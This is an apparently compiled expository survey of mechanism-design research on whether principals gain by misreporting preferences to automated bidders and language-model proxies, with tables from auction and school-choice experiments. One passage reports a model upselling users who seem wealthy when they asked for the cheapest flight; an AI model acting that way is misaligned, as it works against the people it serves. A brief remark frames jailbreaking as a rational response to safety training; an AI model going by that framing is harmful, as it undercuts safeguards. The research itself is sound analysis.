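Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, repeatedly asked nine open models for preferences about air travel, restaurants and consumer products. Each model's most likely answers settled quickly, and the choice of model affected the results more than the wording of the prompt. This is compatible with Hung's finding, because Huang and Diggans varied the wording and order of their prompts, while Hung changed the method of asking. The nine models largely disagreed about even the most likely answers, so someone who asks for a restaurant without saying what they like may get much the same suggestion every time from one model and a different one from another model.

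## Whether it pays to be honest with one's own agent

The principals in the last section were trying to tell their agents the truth. Sometimes a principal would do better to lie to the agent, even when the agent is competent and works only for the principal. This can happen even in a second-price auction, where no bidder can gain by lying to the auctioneer.

### Programs that learn to bid

*Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studied simple learning programs rather than language models. Each user tells a program what an item is worth, and the program bids for them in thousands of identical auctions. At first the program bids at random. After each auction, it calculates what every possible bid would have earned and becomes more likely to make the more profitable ones.

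Economists call such programs regret-minimising. Regret is the gap between what the program earned and the most it could have earned by making the same bid in every auction, given the bids its rivals actually made. Over many auctions, the program's average regret falls towards zero.

Suppose two of these programs compete in second-price auctions, one with a value of 1 and the other with a value of 0.50. If both bid their values, the stronger program wins every time and pays 0.50. In Kolumbus and Nisan's simulation, it won almost every time but paid only about 0.27 on average. Once the stronger program had learned to bid above 0.50, the weaker one earned nothing no matter what it bid, so its learning did not favor an honest 0.50 over 0.10. It kept bidding anywhere between 0 and 0.50, and those bids set the price the stronger program paid.

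This gives users a reason to lie. Suppose the item is worth 0.40 to one user and 0.50 to the other. If the first user is honest, their program always loses. If they enter a value of 1 instead, their program wins and pays about 0.27, for a profit of about 0.13 per auction. Larger exaggerations work better because a program with a very high reported value hardly ever bids low enough to lose. The rival's program therefore never learns to favour its own higher bids, and the average price falls towards 0.25.

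The other user can exaggerate too. In equilibrium, one user reports as high a value as possible and the other reports something lower, so the winner is not necessarily the user who values the item more. The seller gets only about half of the lower reported value.

First-price auctions produced the opposite result. The weaker program learned to bid close to its full value and the stronger one learned to bid just above that, so the winner paid roughly the loser's reported value, as is supposed to happen in a second-price auction. This makes honesty the best choice for both users. The user with a value of 0.40 could win by reporting a value of 1, but would pay about 0.50.

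The first-price result also assumes that there are two users with fixed values, that the programs rarely repeat bids that have done badly, and that their bidding eventually settles into a stable pattern. Other regret-minimising programs could behave differently. Suppose the item is worth 1 to both users and their programs always make equal bids, moving between 0, 0.46, 0.64 and 0.73 and spending a quarter of the time at each. Each program earns about 0.27 per auction. No fixed bid would have earned more, so neither program has any regret, yet the average price is 0.46 instead of about 1.

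Honesty is also not the best strategy for users in a first-price auction for two advertising slots, where the lower bidder gets the less prominent slot. Kolumbus and Nisan could not derive the bids from theory, so they fitted a formula to simulated bids and used it to work out what users should report. If two users have the same value, one should report as much as possible and the other about 54% of their true value. The seller's share of the total value then falls from 31% to 11%.

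### Why a competent agent can be worth misleading

The honest user's program made no mistake in the 0.40 example. The rival's program always bid more than 0.40, so the honest user's program could not have won with any bid that made sense for its user. It took the rival's bids as given, as regret-minimising programs do, but the user could see that a different report would change what the rival's program learned.

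Kolumbus and Nisan generalise this in a companion paper, *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021). In one example, two firms use programs to decide how much to produce. With the figures scaled up to whole numbers, the price is 120 minus the total output, and each unit costs either firm 60 to make. Each firm reports its costs to its own program, and the programs then reach the equilibrium for the reported costs.

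| Reported costs (A, B) | Output (A, B) | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 60 | 20, 20 | 80 | 400 | 400 |
| 45, 60 | 30, 15 | 75 | 450 | 225 |
| 48, 48 | 24, 24 | 72 | 288 | 288 |

By reporting 45, firm A makes its own program produce too much. If firm B still produced 20 units, the price would be 70 and A's profit would fall to 300. But B's program responds by cutting its output to 15, which raises A's profit to 450.

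Firm B has the same temptation. When each firm chooses its best report given the other's, both report 48 and earn 288, much less than they would have earned if both had been honest. Their customers benefit from the lower price.

Lying to one's agent doesn't always end this badly. In games like matching pennies, where one player wants to match the other's choice and the other wants to avoid a match, either user can gain by lying if the other is honest. But once both have settled on their best lies, they earn the same as if both had been honest. Kolumbus and Nisan also prove that lying can help a user who has one strategy that is best whatever the others do. Lying helps when that user would gain by publicly committing to a different strategy first, because a false report works like such a commitment.

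All of these gains come from rivals that adapt. If a language model makes only one sealed bid, its rivals have nothing to learn from, so this particular reason to lie does not apply.

### Advertisers and their automated bidders

Advertisers already delegate bidding to programs, and *Autobidding Equilibria in Sponsored Shopping* (2026) describes this as the standard in online advertising. An advertiser sets a limit, such as a total budget or a maximum average cost per sale, and the program bids in a separate auction for each search. It tries to maximize the total value it wins within the limit, rather than profit.

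Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth (2023), in *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World*, asked whether advertisers should report these limits honestly. In one of their examples, an advertiser wins more by understating its budget. It has a budget of 20 and competes against a rival with 49 in second-price auctions for four searches. Each program bids the same multiple of its advertiser's value on every search. Winning bids are in bold.

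| | Search 1 | Search 2 | Search 3 | Search 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the advertiser | 2.1 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Value to the rival | 1 | 20 | 25 | 100 |
| Reported budget 20: advertiser's bids | **1.5** | **28** | 21 | 14 |
| Reported budget 20: rival's bids | 0.9 | 18.2 | **22.8** | **91** |
| Reported budget 10: advertiser's bids | **2.1** | **40** | **30** | 20 |
| Reported budget 10: rival's bids | 0.2 | 4.3 | 5.4 | **21.7** |

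If the advertiser reports honestly, it wins two searches worth 42.1 and pays 19.1. If it reports a budget of 10, it wins three searches worth 72.1 and pays 10. Both sets of bids are equilibria, because neither program can afford to win another search.

An honest report also allows the better outcome, since an advertiser that can spend 20 can spend 10. The lie helps by ruling out the worse outcome. For a budget of 10 to cover only the first two searches, bids would have to be so low that the rival's program could afford search 2 as well. If neither program may bid above its advertiser's values, only the three-search outcome remains.

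Whether the lie is worthwhile therefore depends on what the advertiser expects after an honest report. Alimohammadi and colleagues use a strict test that requires every equilibrium after an honest report to be at least as good as every equilibrium after a false one. Second-price and first-price auctions both fail this test, for budgets and for cost targets.

Liaw and Zhu (2025), in *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, object that this test compares the worst result of honesty with the best result of lying. They compare worst with worst and best with best. On both comparisons, an advertiser with a cost target can't gain by reporting a lower target in a second-price auction, whether it is cautious and always expects the worst equilibrium or optimistic and always expects the best. Liaw and Zhu don't consider targets above the true one, because reporting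 one could make the advertiser overspend.

This comparison is fairer, but it doesn't settle the question. The proof for programs that can bid freely relies on equilibria in which the winners bid infinitely high, which no real program would do. For programs that bid the same multiple of value on every search, Liaw and Zhu prove the result only for two advertisers. They also leave out budgets. Without limits on bids, an advertiser with a budget wins everything in its best equilibrium and nothing in its worst, whatever budget it reports. An advertiser who knows from experience that reporting a lower budget leads to a better equilibrium would still have a reason to do so.

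Alimohammadi and colleagues found that one arrangement passes their strict test: a first-price auction in which each program must bid the same multiple of value on every search. This isn't the best way to bid in a first-price auction, so advertisers might get around the restriction by splitting a campaign into several with different limits. *Revenue Guarantees in Autobidding Platforms* (2026) reports that a 2019 evaluation of this arrangement with real-world data found only a very small incentive to misreport values and budgets.

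Honesty can also be optimal without that restriction when two advertisers value searches similarly, so that both compete strongly for every search. Their values are not similar in the four-search example, where the advertiser values search 2 twice as highly as the rival does, and the rival values search 4 five times as highly as the advertiser does.

### Measuring the temptation to lie

Each of these results applies to particular programs and auctions. Dube's work from July 2026 gives a condition that covers any proxy.

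Let θ be the principal's true preferences and t the report they give the proxy, which may be false. The proxy turns the report into a message π(t), such as a bid. Let U(m) be the principal's expected payoff from message m, judged by their true preferences and with the other participants reporting honestly to their own proxies. The reachable messages are those that the proxy would send after some report. Within-range regret, W, is then

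W = (the highest U(m) among reachable messages) − U(π(θ)).

The most that the principal can gain by lying, G, is

G = (the highest U(π(t)) among all reports) − U(π(θ)).

The two definitions give the same value. One takes the highest payoff over all reports, the other takes the highest payoff over all reachable messages, and both subtract the same honest payoff. The two highest payoffs are equal because every report leads to a reachable message and every reachable message comes from some report.

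Honesty is therefore optimal exactly when W is zero. This happens when the proxy is loyal, meaning that it responds to an honest report with the best message it can send for the principal. So Huang and colleagues can safely assume that people are truthful with their elicitation proxies if those proxies are loyal.

A proxy that gives its principal no reason to lie can still be useless. Within-range regret measures how much the principal could gain by lying to the proxy, so it counts only bids the proxy can make. It is zero for a program that bids 10 whatever its principal types, because no lie would change the bid. Ordinary regret compares the honest bid with every possible bid, including those the proxy would never make, so it is at least as large. In 60,000 random games with random limits on what the proxy could do, Dube found that within-range regret was lower than ordinary regret in 58%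 of cases and zero in 20%.

The identity also applies to Kolumbus and Nisan's learning programs, as long as U includes how rivals' programs respond. The honest program with a value of 0.40 had almost no regret in the ordinary sense, because no sensible bid would have beaten its rival's bids. But its within-range regret was at least 0.13, the profit its user could have made by entering 1.

### A cap that rewards exaggeration

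Dube's main example is a loyal proxy whose bids pass through a cap. A client has a value of 200 in a first-price auction, and the only rival's bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 300. A bid of b earns an expected (200 − b) × b/300, which is highest at b = 100. The cap leaves bids of up to 40 unchanged and reduces any amount above 40 to 40% of its size.

If the client reports 200, the proxy chooses a bid of 100, which the cap reduces to 40 + 0.4 × 60 = 64. The expected profit is 136 × 64/300 = 29.0. If the client reports 380, the proxy chooses 190, which the cap reduces to 40 + 0.4 × 150 = 100. This is the bid the client wanted, and its expected profit is 33.3. The within-range regret is the difference, 4.3.

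The incentive grows with the client's value because the cap reduces higher bids by more. In the table, "best report" means the best of the 25 reports that Dube tested, which were spaced 25 apart.

| Value | Bid after an honest report | Expected profit | Best profit after any report | Best report ÷ value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 44 | 8.2 | 8.3 | 1.25 |
| 150 | 54 | 17.3 | 18.8 | 1.67 |
| 200 | 64 | 29.0 | 33.3 | 1.88 |
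| 250 | 74 | 43.4 | 52.1 | 2.00 |
| 300 | 84 | 60.5 | 74.9 | 2.00 |

A client has to know roughly how the cap works to exploit it. A client with a value of 200 who reports 600 ends up bidding 144 and earns 26.9, less than they would have earned by being honest.

Exaggeration is even more costly without the cap. If the provider removes it in an update and the client still reports 380, the proxy bids 190 and earns 6.3, compared with 33.3 after an honest report of 200. The lie gains 4.3 if the cap is in place and loses 27 if it isn't, so a client choosing between these two reports should lie only if they are at least 86% sure of the cap. Within-range regret measures what a fully informed principal could gain, but most people know much less about their agents.

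### Why a constraint can't do everything

The cap belongs to a wider class of constraints that Dube calls guardrails. A provider might want a constraint to have three properties:

- It is binding, so an honest report no longer leads to the principal's best action.
- It is truthful, so an honest report is still the principal's best choice.
- It preserves capability, so the principal's best action is still reachable through some report.

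Dube proves that when there is a single best action, no constraint can be binding while leaving that action reachable and honesty optimal. Suppose the best action is reachable and honesty is optimal. An honest report must then earn at least as much as any other report, including one that leads to the best action. Only the best action earns that much, so the honest report must lead to it too, and the constraint isn't binding.

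The properties lost depend on the cap. The table shows four caps for the client with a value of 200, whose best possible profit is 33.3. The first and third come from Dube's work, and the other two are for comparison.

| Cap | Honest bid | Honest profit | Recoverable by lying | Out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of any excess over 40 | 64 | 29.0 | 4.3 | 0 |
| The same, but never above 80 | 64 | 29.0 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
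| Never above 40 | 40 | 21.3 | 0 | 12.0 |
| Never above 120 | 100 | 33.3 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns always add up to an honest client's loss. A designer who wants a binding cap can choose how to divide that loss but can't eliminate it. A cap of 40 makes honesty optimal by removing the better bids, which costs this client almost three times as much as the soft cap does. Under the soft cap, well-informed clients who lie avoid the loss that honest clients bear.

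"Binding" has a slightly unusual meaning here. A constraint is binding if the proxy's action after an honest report differs from the best action it could have taken without the constraint. If the proxy already bids badly, even a constraint that changes nothing counts as binding.

### Twenty-five models under the same cap

Between 11 and 14 July 2026, Dube tested this cap on 25 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI, ranging from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Each model bid for a client in the first-price auction described above, with instructions to maximise the client's expected profit. A program applied the cap to the model's answer, and the model was not told about it.

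Each model answered once for each of 25 reported values from 50 to 650. Dube then calculated what clients with true values of 100, 150, 200, 250 and 300 would have earned from each report. Average within-range regret was above zero for all 25 models, so a client could have gained by exaggerating to any of them. Honesty was optimal in only one case, that of a client with a value of 100 using Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

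| Model | Average within-range regret | Average best report ÷ value |
|---|---|---|
| 17 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.79 | 1.76 |
| GPT-4o | 5.77 | 1.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.38 | 1.51 |
| GPT-4o mini | 4.55 | 1.22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.76 | 1.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.24 | 1.38 |

The 17 models have the same figures because they made the same bids, half the reported value up to a maximum of 300. This rule determines the regret of 5.79, so a three-line program that followed it would have the same regret. The test mainly shows that many models find the right bid in a simple first-price auction.

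GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite have less within-range regret because they bid less accurately, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so their lower figures in the table don't mean better service. A model that bids too much, for instance, partly cancels out the cap, so the client gains less by exaggerating.

In a first-price auction, some of the incentive to lie might come from the payment rule. Dube therefore repeated the test with second-price auctions, using one model from each provider. All five models bid the reported value, up to 300, so honesty would have been optimal without the cap. With the cap, a client with a value of 200 who reports honestly bids 104 and earns an expected 51.3. Reporting 300 raises the bid to 144 and the expected earnings to 61.4.

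Across the five values, the average regret was 5.44 and the average best report was 1.54 times the true value. A client with a value of 300 couldn't gain by lying, because an honest report already led to the highest bid the cap allowed. These results are stronger evidence against the cap than the first-price result, because a strategy-proof auction gives the client no other reason to exaggerate.

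Dube also recalculated the original results with a hard cap of 40. Within-range regret fell to zero for all 25 models, and clients of a model that bid optimally lost an average of 16.2 because the cap ruled out better bids.

### Telling the model about the cap, or giving it a menu

A proxy might avoid the problem if it took the constraint into account when choosing. Dube tested this with the same five models in two ways. One was to give them the formula for the cap, and the other was to give them a menu of bids that the cap would not change, which were a quarter, a half, three quarters or all of the reported value. The table shows the average regret, which is zero when honesty is optimal.

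| Model | Cap hidden | Cap explained | Menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.79 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.79 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Grok 4.3 | 5.79 | 8.98 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 5.79 | 14.1 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o | 5.77 | 9.50 | 9.39 |

When Dube explained the cap, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 correctly calculated which bid to submit to end up with the right one. The other three models miscalculated and overcorrected, which left an honest client worse off than if Dube had not explained the cap.

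The menu removed the need for that calculation, and four models then chose half the client's value every time, even when Dube shuffled the options. GPT-4o nearly always chose three quarters, so its clients would have done best to understate their values by about a third. For example, a client with a value of 200 who reported 133 would have got the ideal bid of 100. GPT-4o had bid almost perfectly when it could name any amount, so the menu seems to have caused the mistake. Khaleti and colleagues' small reasoning models also tended to choose high bids when they chose wrongly from a menu.

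The menu's success is limited evidence because the menu always included the client's ideal bid, so it didn't restrict an honest client. A model that reverses the cap's formula also escapes restriction, because the cap then has no effect on the final bid. Both results fit Dube's theorem, since honesty became optimal once the constraint stopped binding. But a provider with a good reason to hold bids down, such as protecting clients from overpaying, couldn't do so with this menu.

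A menu that really restricted bids would also keep honesty optimal if the model chose the best option on it and a higher report didn't produce a menu with higher bids. But some clients would lose access to their best bid. If the menu for a client with a value of 200 stopped at 64, for instance, the model would choose 64 and the client would earn 29.0, as under the soft cap.

### From an imposed cap to a real agent

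The identity and the theorem about constraints follow from their definitions, so the main uncertainty is how well they describe real agents. Dube ran the experiments alone, and invented the cap and applied it outside the models. Each auction had one item and one rival whose bids followed a known pattern. The clients were numbers in a calculation, so the experiments did not test whether real people would discover the cap or dare to exploit it.

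Principals also describe most things in words rather than with a single number. Someone who wants a quiet hotel could exaggerate how much they hate noise, but would find it hard to know how much to exaggerate. When a proxy accepts free text, there are too many possible reports to check. Calculating within-range regret exactly is intractable in general, although it can be estimated from samples.

In Dube's interpretation, safety training can work like the soft cap, because people have a reason to reword their requests or try to jailbreak a model if it withholds its best answer but would give it in response to a different prompt.

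Real agents can be disloyal without a cap. Priyanshu and colleagues call unrequested upselling to users who seem wealthy "adversarial delegation". When users asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for the cheapest flight, the price gap between those who seemed wealthy and those who seemed poor was $208, so a wealthy user who cared only about price could have saved about that much on average by appearing poor. This loss is within-range regret in dollars, and it came from the model's own behaviour.

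The effect of many principals lying at once is less clear. In a second-price auction where proxies bid the reported value, a cap that leaves every client's best bid reachable need not change who wins or what they pay, because the clients can all exaggerate by enough to make the bids the same as they would be without the cap.

In other settings, a constraint that looks harmless for each principal can hurt all of them. Dube gives the example of two hunters who each choose between a stag and a hare. A hare is worth 3 to the hunter who catches it. A stag is worth 4 to each hunter, but catching it takes both, and a hunter who goes after it alone gets nothing. If the other hunter is equally likely to choose either, going for the stag earns 2 on average, so the hare is better. A constraint that rules out the stag appears to harm neither hunter, but it lowers the most they can earn together from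 8 to 6.

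## Rules, interfaces and tests that make truthful reports more likely

A market operator can change how it asks for a bid or ranking and test how models respond. It usually can't retrain the models that bid in its market or remove the caps that their providers impose.

### Honesty that is easy to recognise

In a strategy-proof mechanism, honesty is always the best choice, but a participant may have to compare many cases to see this. In 2017 the economist Shengwu Li proposed a stricter property, obvious strategy-proofness. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if, at every point where a participant could first depart from the honest strategy, the worst result of staying honest is at least as good as the best result of departing.

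To see that honest bidding is safe in a sealed second-price auction, a bidder has to hold the rivals' bids fixed and compare the honest bid with the alternative case by case. For example, a bidder who values an item at 60 might consider bidding 50. The lower bid looks attractive if the bidder compares its best result, a profit of 60 when nobody else bids anything, with the worst result of bidding 60, a profit of 0. This comparison is misleading because a bid of 60 would also earn 60 if the rivals bid nothing.

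A rising clock auction removes that step. When the price is 50, a bidder who values the item at 60 earns 0 by leaving and at least 0 by staying with a plan to leave at 60. Once the price reaches 60, staying can't earn more than the 0 from leaving.

| Decision (value 60) | Worst result of honesty | Best result of departing from it |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed bid: 60 or 50 | 0 | 60 |
| Clock at 50: stay or leave | 0 | 0 |
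| Clock at 60: leave or stay | 0 | 0 |

In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes tested whether this helps language models. They used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B, with three bidders in each auction and values of up to 49. The clock price rose in steps of 0.50. Bidders couldn't see when rivals dropped out, so they learned nothing new about the competition from the clock.

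| Model | Average bid minus value, sealed | Average bid minus value, clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −3.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −5.3 | −0.3 |

Losing bidders left the clock within 0.33 to 1.16 of their values on average, depending on the model, and none stayed much past its value, so the averages above don't hide high and low bids that cancel out.

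People also bid more accurately with a clock, though perhaps not only because it becomes obvious that honest bidding is best. In a 2022 experiment by Yves Breitmoser and Sebastian Schweighofer-Kodritsch, seeing the clock and learning when rivals dropped out both helped, but making the decisions one at a time had no significant effect of its own.

### One school at a time

Itai Ashlagi and Yannai Gonczarowski proved in 2018 that no obviously strategy-proof version of deferred acceptance works for every set of school priorities. They found one that works for certain priorities, and Zhu, Shah and Parkes used priorities of that kind. Their setup had four students and four schools, and every school gave the same two students priority over the other two.

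This version asks one student at a time whether a particular remaining school is their favourite, instead of collecting rankings. A student who says yes gets the school immediately, and one who honestly says no and keeps answering honestly ends up somewhere they like at least as much as the school they turned down.

The two formats are hard to compare because they collect different information. A ranking of four schools contains six pairs, and the researchers measured error as the share of pairs in the wrong order. With full rankings, the average error was 5.8% for Claude, 7.6% for Gemini, 1.0% for GPT-4o and 2.6% for Gemma. With one question at a time, the recorded error was zero for all four, but this figure means very little. If a student prefers Hill to Park but wrongly says yes to Park, the record contains one school and no pairs, so the program records zero error. This probably explains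 why an earlier version of the paper reported almost perfect truthfulness for this format.

The results look different when wrong answers are counted. Claude made 16 errors in 194 decisions (8.2%), and in 13 of them it turned down the best school still available. Gemma made three errors in 210 decisions, while GPT-4o and Gemini made none in 188 and 179. Gemini's record is encouraging, given its rankings. But an error rate of 8.2% of decisions can't be compared directly with one of 5.8% of pairs, so these figures don't show whether the format helped or hurt Claude. It would be fairer to compare how much each student valued the school they ended up with.

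### Explanations that help and prompts that hurt

Changing the format of a market can be expensive, and the step-by-step version may not be available for most school priorities. So the researchers also tried changing only the text around the sealed bid and the full ranking.

One addition laid out the possible payoffs. For the auction, it described two outcomes, winning and paying the second-highest bid or losing and paying nothing, and noted that the bid determines which outcome occurs but not the price a winner pays. For the school setting, it traced what happens after each acceptance or rejection. A shorter addition explained why honesty is safe. Its school version began, "Rejections only redirect, never eliminate," and its auction version repeated the point about winning and price in a few sentences.

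Other prompts had the model think more, either by planning what would happen after one or two rejections or by considering what rivals would do or what they expected it to do. Under both rules, the right answer doesn't depend on any of this.

| Added text | Mean absolute bid error | Pairs of schools in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs laid out | 3.20 → 1.29 | 4.2% → 1.7% |
| Why honesty is safe | 3.20 → 1.95 | 4.2% → 0.2% |
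| What will the others do? | 3.16 → 3.93 | 4.2% → 5.1% |
| What do the others expect of you? | 3.16 → 3.87 | 4.2% → 9.1% |
| Plan for one rejection | – | 4.2% → 7.8% |
| Plan for two rejections | – | 4.2% → 5.1% |

An error of 4.2% is about one misplaced pair in every four lists, and 0.2% is about one in every 80 lists. The other prompts raised error more in some models than in others. Prompting models to plan for one rejection raised Gemma's error from 2.6% to 12.7% and GPT-4o's from 1.0% to 4.8%, but barely affected Claude or Gemini.

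The planning prompt ended by asking, "Does this affect how you should rank schools?" The correct answer is no, but the question suggests that it might be yes. Zhu, Shah and Parkes suspect that such prompts give a model more to strategise about without helping it see that strategising gains it nothing. Instructions about attitude to risk, which also shouldn't affect the ranking, increased errors even more. Telling models to be risk averse raised the ranking error to about 19%.

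One prompt about rivals did help. The models were told that all bidders were rational and knew this about each other, then asked whether there was a strategy all bidders would settle on. Unlike the other prompts about rivals, which invite a guess, this one points towards an answer. The average bid error fell from 3.16 to 2.13, and the models wrote less about their opponents.

The bidding results are less certain than they appear in the table. The two helpful explanations reduced errors in all four models, and each effect is statistically significant on its own. But both effects narrowly miss significance when the researchers correct for having tried 20 texts or treat each model as a single observation.

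An explanation of why truthful reporting is safe also has to be true. Under the Boston mechanism, a student rejected by one school can lose a place at another as a result, so a proxy that accepted the same reassurance there could leave its principal with their last choice, as happened to Ben.

### Better bids without better reasons

The researchers checked whether an operator could tell from a model's explanation if such a text had worked. Every auction bid in these experiments came with a short plan, and they searched 21,990 plans for phrases that showed, for example, an understanding of the rule, an intention to bid low or worries about overpaying.

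Giving models a text on why honesty is safe cut the bid error by more than a third, but none of the 600 plans they wrote after reading it repeated its central point. Giving them a layout of the payoffs improved bids more, yet the share of plans that mentioned the second-price rule barely changed, from 33.0% to 32.7%. When a prompt asked models to consider the worst case for each possible bid, the share of plans that discussed worst cases rose from 2% to 43%, but the bid error fell only from 3.24 to 3.07.

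The amounts named in the plans nearly always matched the bids, but the reasons given with them didn't reliably show whether the help had worked. The clock auctions were similar. Claude dropped out an average of 0.43 away from its value when it didn't state the rule of staying until the price reached its value, and 0.27 away when it did.

A phrase search can miss an idea expressed in unexpected words, so the researchers had a second model read a sample of 2,573 plans without seeing the bids. It agreed only moderately with the phrase search, but it also found that few plans explained why honesty was safe (2.7% of those by the four models). The plans were short, typically 68 words, and a model may work out more than it writes down, so the results don't rule out that an explanation improved the models' understanding. Anyone who wants to know whether an explanation improved the bids should look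 at the bids rather than the plans.

### Describing a sealed bid as a clock

Shah and colleagues tried to get the benefit of a clock auction in a sealed second-price auction by telling bidders to treat their bid as the price at which they would automatically drop out as the price on a clock rose. In Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch's experiment, a similar description made people bid more truthfully.

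| Model | Error, standard description | Error, clock description | Bids within 2% of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.8% | 6.2% | 28% → 45% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8.1% | 7.1% | 28% → 7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.0% | 9.3% | 62% → 37% |

Shah and colleagues tested Gemma 3 27B separately, and it improved from 26.3% to 13.5%. They count Claude as a success because its average error fell. A principal might disagree, because Claude went from bidding its value more than a quarter of the time to almost never doing so, and its average bid went from slightly too high to slightly too low.

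They explain Gemini's result by noting that it was already close to truthful and had little room to improve. That would explain a lack of improvement, but not why its error nearly doubled. An actual clock auction greatly reduced Gemini's error, so imagining a clock seems to be a different task from answering at each price. Zhu, Shah and Parkes found the same split when they tried a clock description. Gemma did much better and Gemini much worse, with no reliable effect overall.

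### What these aids offer stronger models

These aids helped only models from 2024 or early 2025. The newer models in *Engineering Simplicity*, such as GPT-5, bid almost exactly their values in the standard sealed auction with or without these explanations. The second model judged that 45% of the newer models' plans already explained why honesty was safe.

Wording can still mislead a model, and the clearest case is the "price to win" description given to Claude Sonnet 5. Wording also affects bidding in clock auctions. Claude Sonnet 5 dropped out within 0.49 of its value on average when the prompt described bidders' values as independent, but within 2.12 when it described them as partly shared, although the best strategy is the same. An operator that switches to a clock to help older models could also lose usable bids from a newer one, as Shah and colleagues did with GPT-5-mini.

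For an auction this familiar, an operator now has more to gain from removing confusing descriptions than from adding helpful ones. Matching may be different. Zhu, Shah and Parkes report the school explanations only for the four older models, and in Hoshino and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash still misreported under some strategy-proof procedures, particularly top trading cycles. Adding a sentence on why honesty is safe under those procedures would take almost no effort to try.

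### Why nobody can check every case

Better wording makes honest reports more likely but doesn't guarantee them, so an operator may want to measure how much participants could still gain by misreporting. Testing every false report against every combination of other participants' preferences is possible only in small markets. A bidder who can report any of 1,000 values for each of ten items has 10^30 possible reports.

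Dube shows that there is probably no way to calculate the benefit of a lie quickly in every market. To prove this, Dube constructs a market in which each of the other participants has one of two types, which stand for "true" and "false". A lie helps one particular participant exactly when the others' types satisfy a logical formula. Checking whether the lie could ever help therefore requires checking whether any combination of types satisfies the formula, a famous problem for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Calculating the average gain from the lie requires counting all the combinations that satisfy the formula, which is at least as hard. With 30 other participants, there are more than a billion possible combinations.

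This result concerns the worst case. When the possible reports fit in a short table, a computer can check them all, and Dube's own tests used only 25 reports and five true values. A proxy that accepts any sentence a person might type has too many possible reports to check one by one.

### What a sample can show

The practical alternative is to test a sample. The tester draws preferences for all the participants and calculates the payoffs when everyone is honest. The tester then tries different false reports for one participant while the others stay honest, averages the gain from each false report over many draws, and takes the largest average. Dube proposes recording the result in a certificate that lists the market rules, the exact version of the proxies, the estimated largest gain, the number of samples and the confidence level. For example, a certificate could certify with 95% confidence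 that no client of a given version can gain more than 5 by misreporting.

The number of samples needed, N, grows roughly in proportion to

H²(d + ln(n/δ))/ε²,

where H is the highest possible payoff, n is the number of participants, δ is the chance that the certificate is wrong, and ε is the tolerance, or the error allowed in the estimated gain. The remaining term, d, measures how intricately the gains can vary from one proxy and situation to another.

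Because the tolerance ε is squared, halving it takes about four times as many samples, and cutting it from 10 to 1 takes about 100 times as many. Increasing confidence requires far fewer additional samples. With three participants and d equal to 1, reducing the chance of a wrong certificate from 5% to 0.1% raises the term in brackets only from 5.1 to 9.0, so the number of samples less than doubles.

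The formula is most useful for simple proxies. Dube shows that d is a small constant for an autobidder that multiplies every value by the same number. No comparable figure exists for a language model that reads free text, so the formula shows how the required sample size grows but not how large the sample must be. The sample also has to resemble the market. A test on invented clients with modest budgets gives little evidence of what a rich client could gain.

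### Searches that miss the best lie

More samples don't help if the tester fails to find the most profitable lie in each one. *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) measured how serious this problem can be in auctions whose rules are neural networks, trained to raise as much revenue as possible while leaving bidders little reason to lie. Regret here is the most a bidder could gain by misreporting when the other bids stay fixed.

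Developers of such auctions usually estimate regret with a search program. It starts from random false bids, adjusts each in small steps in whatever direction increases the bidder's profit, and keeps the best result. If the search stops too early or starts from the wrong bids, it misses profitable lies and underestimates how much a bidder could gain by lying.

You et al. repeated the estimates with a better search. The table gives average regret for three bidders and ten items, where each bidder values each item at up to 1.

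| Auction network | Regret with its original search | Regret with the better search |
|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
| ALGnet | 0.0016 | 0.0047 |
| RegretFormer | 0.0052 | 0.3658 |

RegretNet's original estimate of how much bidders could gain by misreporting held up, because its developers had searched hard for profitable misreports. RegretFormer's estimate was about 70 times too low, and more than 450 times too low in one auction with two bidders and two items. RegretFormer had also reported the highest revenue of the three, but that figure assumes honest bids, and its bidders have a clear incentive to misreport.

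A limited search was enough to show that ALGnet's original search had failed. The researchers looked for the best lie about a single item while keeping the bids on the other nine truthful. This gained bidders an average of 0.0022, more than the 0.0016 that the original search found when it could change all ten bids.

With five bidders and ten items, a quick search of ALGnet by the usual method took three hours and found a regret of 0.00015. A thorough search took 217 hours and found 0.0052, about 35 times as much. A method from You et al. finds the best lie for each item separately, then starts its search from those lies. It reached the same 0.0052 in just over an hour.

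These networks set the rules of an auction and don't bid for anyone, so the size of the errors may not carry over to language model proxies. The underlying problem still applies, because a search can find a profitable lie but can't prove that no better one exists. Its estimate of the gain from lying is therefore a minimum. Sampling more cases makes the average more precise but doesn't correct the underestimate.

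Dube acknowledges this and recommends either an exact calculation, which is possible for some simple networks, or a search from many well-chosen starting points. Only the exact calculation supports an upper limit on the gain from lying. In a small auction where You and colleagues could try every lie, their improved search still found a gain of only 0.00038, when the true figure was 0.00039. For a commercial model that a tester can reach only through prompts, a certificate based on a search means the tester found no lie worth more than the stated amount.

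### When the model changes

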